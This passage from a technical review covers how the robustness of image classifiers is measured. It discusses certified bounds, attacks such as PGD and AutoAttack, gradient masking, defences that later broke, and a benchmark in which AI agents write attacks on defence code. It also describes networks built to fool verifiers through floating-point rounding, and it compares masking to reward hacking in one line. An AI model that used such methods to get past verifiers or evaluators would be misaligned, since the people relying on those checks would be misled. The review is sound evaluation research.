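| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28 to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49 to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60 to 35.92% |
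| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81 to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35 to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the narrower one's, but the ranges for their robust accuracy overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. Settling this would take a lot of computing time, since the 2,994 time-outs across all six networks already account for about 35 days.

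There are fewer time-outs at 8/255, although a larger radius makes any one network harder to verify. This is probably because each network was trained for its own radius. Training for 8/255 evidently produced networks that are much easier to verify but label only 57% of the unperturbed images correctly.

The 35.49% is below the roughly 40% that Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported for networks built from a different kind of unit, which limits how fast the output can change in the l_infinity norm. Empirical figures at the same radius are far higher. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, for a much larger network with a standard accuracy of about 94%.

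Better proofs for the certified network would close little of the gap between 35% and 74%. Its true value is known to within 1.34 points, so even a perfect verifier could raise its figure only to 36.83%. The 74% figure belongs to a different, larger network, and the rest of the gap must come from that difference. The larger network may be more robust, since its training did not have to keep it easy to verify, or it may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, or both. The two published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. That would take a useful certified bound for the larger network or a stronger attack on it.

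### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All these proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation. The result can depend on the precision and on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In double precision, the answer is 1. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so the answer is 0. Double precision has the same problem at 2^53, where computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1.

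An attacker who supplies the network can exploit the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a network computes s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from constants and adds 1000·(1 − s) to the score of one class. In real arithmetic, s is 1 and the score doesn't change, so a proof of robustness remains correct. In single precision, s is 0 and the network assigns that class to almost every input. Szász and colleagues built networks that use similar methods to detect the precision or the order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly.

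A proof about the deployed system must cover every order in which that system might add its numbers, and on parallel hardware this order can change from one run to the next. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not provide this coverage, because it only makes the proof about the real-number network more reliable. Szász and colleagues prove that ordinary interval arithmetic, even with careful rounding, does not guarantee it either, since it bounds the deployed result only if the verifier happens to use an order that produces the most extreme value. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have known limits.

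Without an attacker, rounding matters mainly when the margin is close to zero. This happened in VNN-COMP 2025, where some counterexamples changed the label on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify which software evaluates counterexamples. If a counterexample meets the output condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle borderline cases for every implementation.

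## Attacks as one-sided tests

No verifier gives a useful bound for the large networks that lead the robustness rankings, so their published figures come from attacks. Attacks are practical on networks of this size because they test only a few hundred or a few thousand points in each ball. The conclusions we can draw from a failed attack depend on how it selects those points.

### Projected gradient descent

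Many attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD needs a loss, which is a single number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. Despite its name, the attack climbs, since it looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss. For an l_infinity ball of radius ε, it works as follows:

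1. Choose a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each input value, this gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises.
3. Move every input value by the same small step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any value more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest limit, as does any value outside the range of valid pixels.
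5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or a preset number of steps runs out.
6. If the label has not changed, restart from another random point.

Step 3 uses only the sign of each gradient component, which suits the l_infinity norm. For the l_2 norm, the step moves along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

The table shows a run on the linear classifier from the background section, which has weights (2, −3, 6) and a score of 2.1 at the original input. The radius is 0.25, the step is 0.1, and the label changes when the score reaches zero.

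| Step | Perturbation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.10, −0.20, 0.05) | 3.2 |
| 1 | (0, −0.10, −0.05) | 2.1 |
| 2 | (−0.10, 0, −0.15) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (−0.20, 0.10, −0.25) | −0.1 |
| 4 | (−0.25, 0.20, −0.25) | −0.5 |
| 5 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | −0.65 |

The attack finds an adversarial example at step 3 and could stop there. If it continues, from step 4 onward the projection keeps the first and third values at the edge of the ball, and at step 5 the attack reaches the lowest score in the ball. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack ends at the same point wherever it starts. For a linear classifier, a long enough run that found no adversarial example would therefore prove robustness. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes from one linear region to the next, so where a run ends depends on where it started.

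### What success and failure prove

If the attack finds a point x' in the ball of radius ε around x that the classifier labels differently from x, the classifier is not robust at x for radius ε or any larger radius, and the minimum distortion of x is at most the distance from x to x'. This proves nothing about other test inputs.

A failed attack shows only that the classifier gives the correct label at the points in the ball that the attack checked. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts checks about 2,000 points, while the ball around a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 corners alone. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example with this same attack and a small convolutional network. At a radius of 0.1, the attack could not change the label of an image of an eight, although an adversarial example exists.

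Across a test set, a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks usually need more computation, so evaluators have to trade tightness against computation. They can also combine attacks by counting an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. Adding another attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

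### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard set of this kind. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then continues from the best point so far.
- The same method with a different loss, aimed at one wrong label after another. This loss does not change if a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, which can otherwise make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.
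- An attack that looks for the nearest point on the boundary between labels instead of the highest loss in the ball.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

Evaluators do not have to tune any settings, so results from different papers are comparable. Avoiding tuning matters because someone who tunes an attack against their own defence has little incentive to make the attack strong.

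RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. Its maintainers argue that AutoAttack usually estimates robustness accurately without an adaptive attack, provided that the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts. It excludes, for example, classifiers that add random noise to their inputs or have mostly zero gradients. The maintainers also invite adaptive attacks, partly because researchers might otherwise design defences to resist AutoAttack in particular. For each model, the leaderboard lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, labelled "best known".

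In the most common setting, CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity radius of 8/255, the leading model, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a best known robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for a PGD-trained network from 2018. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, RobustBench lists the leader at 42.66%. These figures have not changed recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot with 98 defended models for the CIFAR-10 setting, none newer than 2024.

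The ranking of the top CIFAR-10 networks depends on which attacks are used to evaluate them. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who uses the AutoAttack figures, names it the most robust model. An adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%, just below that of the unmodified network. The best known figure for each network is only an upper bound on its robustness, so the revised ranking does not prove which is more robust either.

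The gap between the two columns gives a rough idea of how often AutoAttack has overestimated robustness. For 82 of the 98 defended models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, no figure is lower than AutoAttack's. Another 12 have a figure at most 0.37 points lower, and the remaining four have figures 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points lower. This is only weak support for the maintainers' claim that AutoAttack is mostly adequate, because there may have been no serious attempt to find a stronger attack for many of the 82.

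### Gradients on the formula network

The network with four ReLU units per clause shows in detail how a gradient attack can miss an adversarial example. Its original input is the centre of the box, with every value at 1/2, and an adversarial example exists exactly when the 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian shows that the output can be written as

g(x) = (1/3) Σ d_i·|x_i − 1/2| − m/2 + Σ min(S/3, 1/3)

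where d_i is the number of times variable i appears in the formula, with or without "not", and m is the number of clauses. The last sum runs over the clauses, and S is the sum of a clause's three literal values.

At the centre, S is 3/2 for every clause. As long as no input is more than 1/6 away from 1/2, S stays at 1 or above, so each clause contributes exactly 1/3 to the last sum. The output is then

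g(x) = −m/6 + (1/3) Σ d_i·|x_i − 1/2|

In this inner box, the output depends on how often each variable appears in the formula, but not on which occurrences are negated. Setting x_1 to 0.6 gives the same output as setting it to 0.4. An attack that follows the gradient moves every input further from 1/2, on whichever side it started, and the gradient contains no information about which of the 2^n corners satisfies the formula.

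One of the two 32-unit networks from the section on hardness is robust, and the other has an adversarial example at (0, 0, 0). Each variable appears eight times in both formulas, so the networks compute the same function throughout the inner box. An attack that stays in that box therefore cannot distinguish them, even if it uses gradients.

Farther out, some clauses have S below 1 and the negations start to affect the gradient, but the gradient still never moves an input back across 1/2. Suppose x_i is above 1/2. The distance term pushes it up with a slope of d_i/3. At most d_i clauses contain "not x_i", and each can push it down with a slope of at most 1/3, so the total slope is never negative. The same argument with the signs reversed applies below 1/2.

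Every run of PGD on this network ends at a point that rounds to the same assignment as its random start. Rounding never lowers the output, so a run can succeed only if that assignment satisfies the formula. If it does, small enough steps lead to the matching corner. A run with hundreds of gradient computations therefore has the same chance of success as guessing one assignment at random and checking it.

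Starting from the centre, as some attacks do, can be worse than guessing. Every literal unit is then at its crease, where common software sets the slope to 0. Only the overflow units contribute to the gradient, and because their weights are negative, the attack moves each input towards the value that makes most of its literals false. For the formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3), it moves x3 to 0, leaves x1 and x2 at 1/2, and stops there, where the score and gradient are both 0. Six of the eight assignments would have exceeded the threshold of 1/2.

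### What restarts can repair

Restarting an attack from new random points compensates for an unlucky starting point. If one run succeeds with probability p, then k independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the two-clause formula, p is 3/4, so two random starts find an adversarial example 94% of the time. For the vulnerable 32-unit network, p is 1/8, so ten random starts find one 74% of the time and fifty find one 99.9% of the time.

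Adding the outputs of 20 separate copies of that network, each with its own three inputs, gives a combined network with 60 inputs and 640 ReLU units. Its only satisfying assignment sets all 60 variables to false, so p is 1 in 2^60. At a million restarts per second, the attack would take about 36,500 years on average to succeed. The results until then would look reassuring, because an average run ends with an output of 46.7, well below the threshold of 53.2, even though the true maximum is 53.3.

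This network is easy to evaluate exactly. The copies share no inputs, so a verifier that uses this fact can try the eight assignments for each copy separately, which takes 160 checks. A search that changed three neighbouring inputs at a time and kept every improvement would also succeed quickly. The attack therefore failed because it was poorly suited to this network, not because of NP-hardness.

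If 10,000 independent restarts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that p, the probability that the attack succeeds from a random start, is below about 0.03%. But an adversarial example can still exist, as it does in the 20-copy network, where p is far smaller than this bound.

Restarts sometimes help a great deal. RobustBench lists one defence whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% after one run of a PGD variant and 30 restarts of Square Attack. But if a defence makes gradients misleading everywhere in the ball, every restart of a gradient attack has the same weakness, and a different kind of attack is a better use of the computation. Even a varied set of polynomial-time attacks, randomised or not, cannot reliably find an adversarial example on every network that has one, unless NP is contained in BPP.

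### Measured against exact distances

The formula networks show how badly an attack can do. Researchers have also measured attacks on trained networks by comparing them with exact solvers, using networks small enough for the solvers to handle.

Marro and Lombardi ran the largest of these comparisons. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three architectures per dataset and three training methods per architecture. Two of the training methods used adversarial examples from PGD. For 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven attacks, including PGD and random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. They then computed the exact minimum l_infinity distortion with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

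The pool's distances were on average 4.09% too high on MNIST and 2.21% too high on CIFAR-10. A straight-line fit between these distances and the true ones explained more than 99% of the variation. A set of attack parameters that needed less computation, about eight hours on a desktop computer, did almost as well on MNIST (4.65%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10 (2.04%). The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and dropping random noise and the simplest gradient attack made almost no difference.

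A 4% error in distance usually means a small error in robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, an attack that overstates every distance by 4.09% misses only the inputs whose true minimum distortion lies between 0.096 and 0.1. If distortions were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, that would be about 2% of inputs. Marro and Lombardi also suggest using the fitted line to correct the attack's distances. This could make the estimate more accurate, but the corrected distance would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound, and it would not be a guaranteed lower bound either.

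Their results do not carry over easily to the networks on the leaderboard. The tested networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, while the leading ones have hundreds of millions. With standard training, the tested networks labelled only 48 to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. None of them used a defence that masks gradients, the kind against which attacks are most likely to fail. Marro and Lombardi say that the results may not hold for other defended models.

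They also left out every image for which the solver did not prove an optimum, on average 11.95% of the MNIST examples and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 examples. These could well be the images near which the network is most complicated and on which attacks do worst. If the pool had overstated the distances for these images by 50%, the average overstatement across all images would be about 10% on both datasets. Nobody knows the actual error on the omitted images, because measuring it would require the optima that the solver could not prove.

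Earlier comparisons were smaller or measured something else. Marro and Lombardi name only one similar study, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2017) tested a single attack on 90 MNIST images and a network with about 20,000 parameters. When Tjeng and colleagues introduced their solver, they counted adversarial examples within a fixed radius instead of measuring distances. The solver found more than a strong gradient attack did for all the robust training methods and architectures they considered.

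### Measured against certified accuracy

Certified accuracy can be used to check attack results on somewhat larger networks. An attack can overstate true robust accuracy by at most the gap between empirical and certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for seven-layer networks trained to be easy to verify, using α,β-CROWN for the certified figures.

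| Dataset and radius | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Largest possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

On MNIST at 0.1, AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most two of the 10,000 test images. The wider gaps may come from the verifier running out of time rather than from the attack missing adversarial examples. An older verifiable network on RobustBench gives a similar result at 8/255, with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved.

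When the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is wide, the two measures can disagree about which network is better. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained one network with their own method and one with a rival method, CC-DIST. The CC-DIST network had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%, a range that contains the other network's whole range of 65.20% to 68.38%.

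These checks also cover a favourable selection of networks. Training for verifiability tends to leave few ReLU units undecided within the ball, so the network is closer to linear there, and gradient attacks work best on nearly linear functions. The selection leaves out the "teachers" in the same paper. Each network in the table learned partly from a teacher with the same architecture, which was trained on adversarial examples but not for verification. For every teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 41.99% under AutoAttack, but no useful lower bound to compare this with.

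One of the five teachers can still be ranked against its student. On MNIST at 0.3, AutoAttack reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%, below the student's certified 93.98%, so the student is more robust on that test set even though the teacher's exact robust accuracy is unknown. In the other four pairs the teacher scores higher under AutoAttack, but without a certificate for the teacher, it is unclear which of the two is more robust.

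## Why defences that passed their tests later failed

AutoAttack's figures on RobustBench have mostly held up, partly because the leaderboard excludes the kinds of defence that AutoAttack handles badly. Defences of those kinds have often lost most or all of their published robustness when re-evaluated.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers proposing them all claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network, but offered no proof. Six defences failed completely, one failed partly and two held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a later defence, which gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines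 predictions from several layers. The table gives four of the 2018 results and both 2024 results. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defence | Dataset and radius | Accuracy in the original test | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, scaled l_2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
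| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, l_infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100, l_infinity 8/255 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The re-tests used the same kind of perturbation each defence claimed to resist, so the lower figures do not come from giving the attacker more freedom. For the 2024 defence, Zhang and colleagues repeated the original AutoAttack test on the released code. They used only 100 images per dataset, so each figure could be off by several points, but that error is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10.

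### A staircase with no gradient

Most of these defences looked robust because of gradient masking. A classifier with a single input number, x, can illustrate this. The plain version computes the score 0.6 − x and returns "positive" when the score is above zero. The defended version first rounds x down to a multiple of 0.1, so its score falls in steps rather than along a straight line.

| x | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
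|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Score after rounding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions return "positive" below 0.6 and "negative" at 0.6 and above. They agree on every input, so rounding does not change robustness. At x = 0.45, the minimum distortion is 0.15 for both, so neither is robust with radius 0.2.

The plain score has a slope of −1 everywhere, so PGD goes straight to 0.6. The staircase's slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so PGD never moves from its random start. It succeeds only if that start is between 0.6 and 0.65, which is one eighth of the ball. On a test set of such inputs, true robust accuracy is 0% for both classifiers, but a single run would give an empirical robust accuracy of about 87.5% for the rounded one and 0% for the plain one.

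In an adaptive attack, an evaluator who knows about the rounding can take the slope from the plain score and check each candidate on the rounded classifier. Athalye and colleagues add that the evaluator must design the attack after the developers have completely specified the defence.

Real defences contain such staircase functions. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of reducing an image's bit depth, which rounds every colour value. Thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.69 does not change the row, so the gradient is zero.

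Randomness also makes gradients unreliable, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The developers of the resizing defence in the table considered an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random choices. PixelDefend masks gradients by passing the image through a long chain of computations before classifying it, which makes the gradient shrink. Its developers thought that attacking the whole system would be too difficult and take too much computation, but a simple approximation of the gradient was enough for an attack to succeed.

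Gradient masking can also occur in models without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), standard image classifiers trained on voting data often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Floating-point arithmetic then returned zero gradients, so the classifiers looked more robust than they were. A different loss function overcame the problem.

### Warning signs in the original results

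Some of the original papers contained evidence against their own figures. The thermometer-encoded network scored 80% under an attack that used its gradients, but only 67% when its developers tried adversarial examples made for a different network, so the 80% figure overstated its robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five signs of masked gradients, namely that an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it. The other signs are:

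- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger radius barely lowers accuracy.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the radius has no limit.

Each sign shows that the attack is falling short, because a working attack would not produce it. However, a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

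A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues used a test from earlier work that retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. If the attack then fails on an input, it has missed an adversarial example that exists. The original attack on the 2024 defence passed this test only 60% of the time, so it was unreliable on this network, whatever the defence's true robustness.

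### Selecting for a weak test

Developers usually try many versions of a defence, run the same attack on each and keep the one with the highest accuracy under attack. That accuracy is the sum of the true robust accuracy and the share of inputs on which the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. Choosing the highest value therefore favours versions that are more robust, but also versions whose adversarial examples this particular attack misses more often.

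Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a defence. Their true robust accuracy averages 35% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the attack overstates it by an average of 20 points with a standard deviation of 6. If true accuracy and the overstatement are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring version will score about 67%, but its true robust accuracy will be about 36%. Only about one point of its 12-point measured lead over the average version is real. This gap between measured and true accuracy can arise without anyone intending it, and it grows as the team tests more versions.

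The bias grows as the attack's miss rate varies more between versions. If that rate varied by only half a point, nearly all of the winner's lead would be real. Repeating the same attack on the winner would not reveal the bias, but a new attack designed for that version could. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which developers should not use for tuning.

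Training can have the same effect on a network's weights. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates during training. The thermometer-encoded network learned to resist the weak attack it was trained against, so it scored 80% against that attack but 30% against a better one. A network with ordinary inputs and standard adversarial training scored about 47% at the same radius, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found several more cases in which adding a defence to adversarial training lowered robustness (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

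*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likens gradient masking to reward hacking, in which a learning system raises its measured reward without doing the intended task. It notes that a defence may end up relying on masking despite its designers' best efforts.

### Adaptive tests that missed

By 2020 most developers knew about this problem. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to represent a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. In twelve cases the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the thirteenth they did not reply.

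Many of the original adaptive attacks had been designed for an earlier defence, and the developers reused them without working out what the new defence required. Others used a loss that did not reliably indicate whether an attack had succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues point out that with some of these losses, even an optimiser that always found the loss's maximum in the ball could fail to return an adversarial example. The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the fault was "methodological rather than technical".

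One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, and the score then jumps. The defence was designed to make gradients useless, so PGD's failure against it was the intended result and gave little evidence about whether adversarial examples existed.

The 2024 defence repeated the pattern. AutoAttack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 61.8%, but an ordinary PGD attack with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. Adapting the attack to the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions lowered it to about 11%. The defence's developers had also pointed out that large perturbations made by following its gradients looked like the target class to humans, as they do for many robust networks. This was true even though the defence had very little robustness.

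Re-evaluations can also be wrong. The first version of this one applied several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. Zhang and colleagues then saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

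### Re-evaluations since 2025

More recent tests have not broken every defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) evaluates defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, in the hope of removing the perturbation. One such defence, based on a compression model called Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its gradients, but its accuracy fell sharply under other attacks. Another, based on a model that produces more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. The strongest attack on it was usually the one that used its true gradients, as expected if those gradients are informative. This makes gradient masking less likely for the second model but does not prove that it is robust.

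Complaints about testing have continued. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point to mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets as sources of bias. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented at ICML 2026, call robustness to l_p perturbations "largely unsolved" and say that many evaluations still lack rigour. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote *Position* and took part in several of the re-evaluations above, so its verdict is not independent of those re-evaluations, although the adversarial examples themselves do not depend on anyone's judgement.

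AI agents can do part of the re-testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives an agent a defence's code and 1,000 images, from which it has to produce adversarial examples. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unperturbed images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) includes newer results.

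| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

In 2025, agents broke more than a third of the research implementations by this benchmark's measure, although Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. All the models in the table are old by late 2026, so current agents can probably do more than it shows.

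The defences that the agents failed to break are not necessarily robust. The March 2025 version divides an attack into four steps and reports how far each agent got. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations. In 20 of these, it could not get the classifier running in the required form, and in another nine it could not obtain a usable gradient. No agent in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of the TensorFlow software library. A successful attack is not conclusive either, because the benchmark may use simplified versions of some defences or run them with poor settings.

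Many published results are difficult to re-test. While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, but after a few hours on each they could get the code to work for only 46. They attribute most of the failures to outdated software and missing instructions, and do not suggest that the results in those papers are wrong.

### The hardness of finding robust weights

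Marro and Lombardi propose a deeper reason why defences keep failing. They study how hard it is to attack a given network, and also how hard it is to choose a network's parameters (its weights and constants) so that it is robust. They prove that deciding whether any permitted choice of parameters makes a ReLU network robust at even one input is complete for the complexity class Sigma-2-P.

The attack problem is to decide whether any input in the ball changes the label. Robust training adds a search for parameters under which no such input exists. It contains the attack problem, because checking one choice of parameters means deciding whether an attack on it can succeed.

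The proof again uses logical formulas, but now some variables are parameters and the others are inputs. Take one parameter p, two inputs a and b, and the formula

(p or a) and (not p or b) and (not p or not b)

The network changes its label when the inputs satisfy the formula. If the developer sets p to false, an attacker can satisfy the formula by making a true. If the developer sets p to true, the last two clauses require b to be both true and false, which is impossible, so the network is robust. With 50 parameters and 50 inputs, the developer has about 10^15 choices, and for each one the attacker has about 10^15 possible inputs.

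A problem is in Sigma-2-P if every yes-answer has short evidence that a fast program could check, given instant answers to NP questions. For robust training, the evidence is the list of parameters. Complexity theorists expect Sigma-2-P to be larger than NP, although this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If they are right, robust training is harder in the worst case than attacking.

Marro and Lombardi see this gap as a reason for the long record of broken defences. They acknowledge that the theorem describes the worst case, but argue that the main features it relies on also matter in practice: neural networks can learn functions as complicated as logical formulas, and a robust network must resist every perturbation while an attacker needs only one. They also note that formulas with this two-level structure are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems.

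### Hardness or poor testing?

In each broken defence, the classifier was not robust and the original test failed to detect this. The theorem concerns the difficulty of finding robust parameters, so it could help explain why the classifier was not robust. It does not explain why the developers missed adversarial examples that other researchers soon found.

NP-hardness does not explain the second failure for these defences, because Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples with 100 to 10,000 gradient steps per input, and each step takes polynomial time. The attacks that the developers of random resizing and PixelDefend had dismissed as infeasible worked on ordinary hardware. In the March 2025 version of AutoAdvExBench, an agent's attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Even an exact solver would not have helped some of the original evaluators, because they were maximising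 the wrong loss.

Attacking ReLU networks is also computationally hard in the worst case, yet attackers succeeded repeatedly, and the published robustness figures did not last long. It is therefore risky to infer from a worst-case theorem that computational hardness is why robust training fails in practice.

The theorem also does not explain why some defences failed and others survived. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of standard adversarial training, which its developers had tested with strong iterative attacks and checked for all five signs of masking. In the worst case, the parameters of an adversarially trained network are just as hard to optimise as those of a thermometer-encoded one, so differences in testing and design better explain why the first defence survived and the second failed.

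Marro and Lombardi say that the theorem applies only to robustness built in during training, but their list of broken defences includes detectors and purifiers, which act when the classifier receives an input. The theorem does extend to fast purifiers, because a fast purifier and the network behind it together form one polynomial-time classifier. Detectors can refuse to give a label, so they need a different definition of robustness.

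To fall outside the theorem, a defence has to solve a harder problem at prediction time. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every input and flags the input if another label lies within epsilon. If someone submits an adversarial example x' made from x, then x lies within epsilon of x' and has a different label, so the attack succeeds and the defence flags x'. However, each prediction requires solving an NP-hard problem, and the defence also flags every ordinary input that has another label within epsilon.

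The first failure, the lack of robustness itself, is harder to explain. Several of the broken defences made little attempt to find robust parameters and added a component that disrupted gradients, so the computational difficulty of robust training does not explain why they failed. Marro and Lombardi also mention more ordinary advantages for attackers, who can study a finished model and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Their experiments compare attacks with exact distances and do not test whether robust parameters exist that training misses. One could test this on very small networks by searching all permitted parameter values and comparing the most robust ones with those that training finds.

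The theorem does limit what better attacks can do for training. A perfect attack, one that instantly found an adversarial example whenever one existed, would make true robust accuracy easy to measure. But unless Sigma-2-P is smaller than complexity theorists expect, no polynomial-time training method could use that attack to find robust parameters whenever they exist. A team whose network stalled at 74% robust accuracy would know that figure was exact, but would have no fast, general way to tell whether the same architecture could do better.

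## Adversarial examples that exist but cannot be found

Better attacks on the broken defences found adversarial examples that the original tests had missed. But a ball can also contain adversarial examples that no feasible computation finds, and in that case more testing will not lower the measured robust accuracy.

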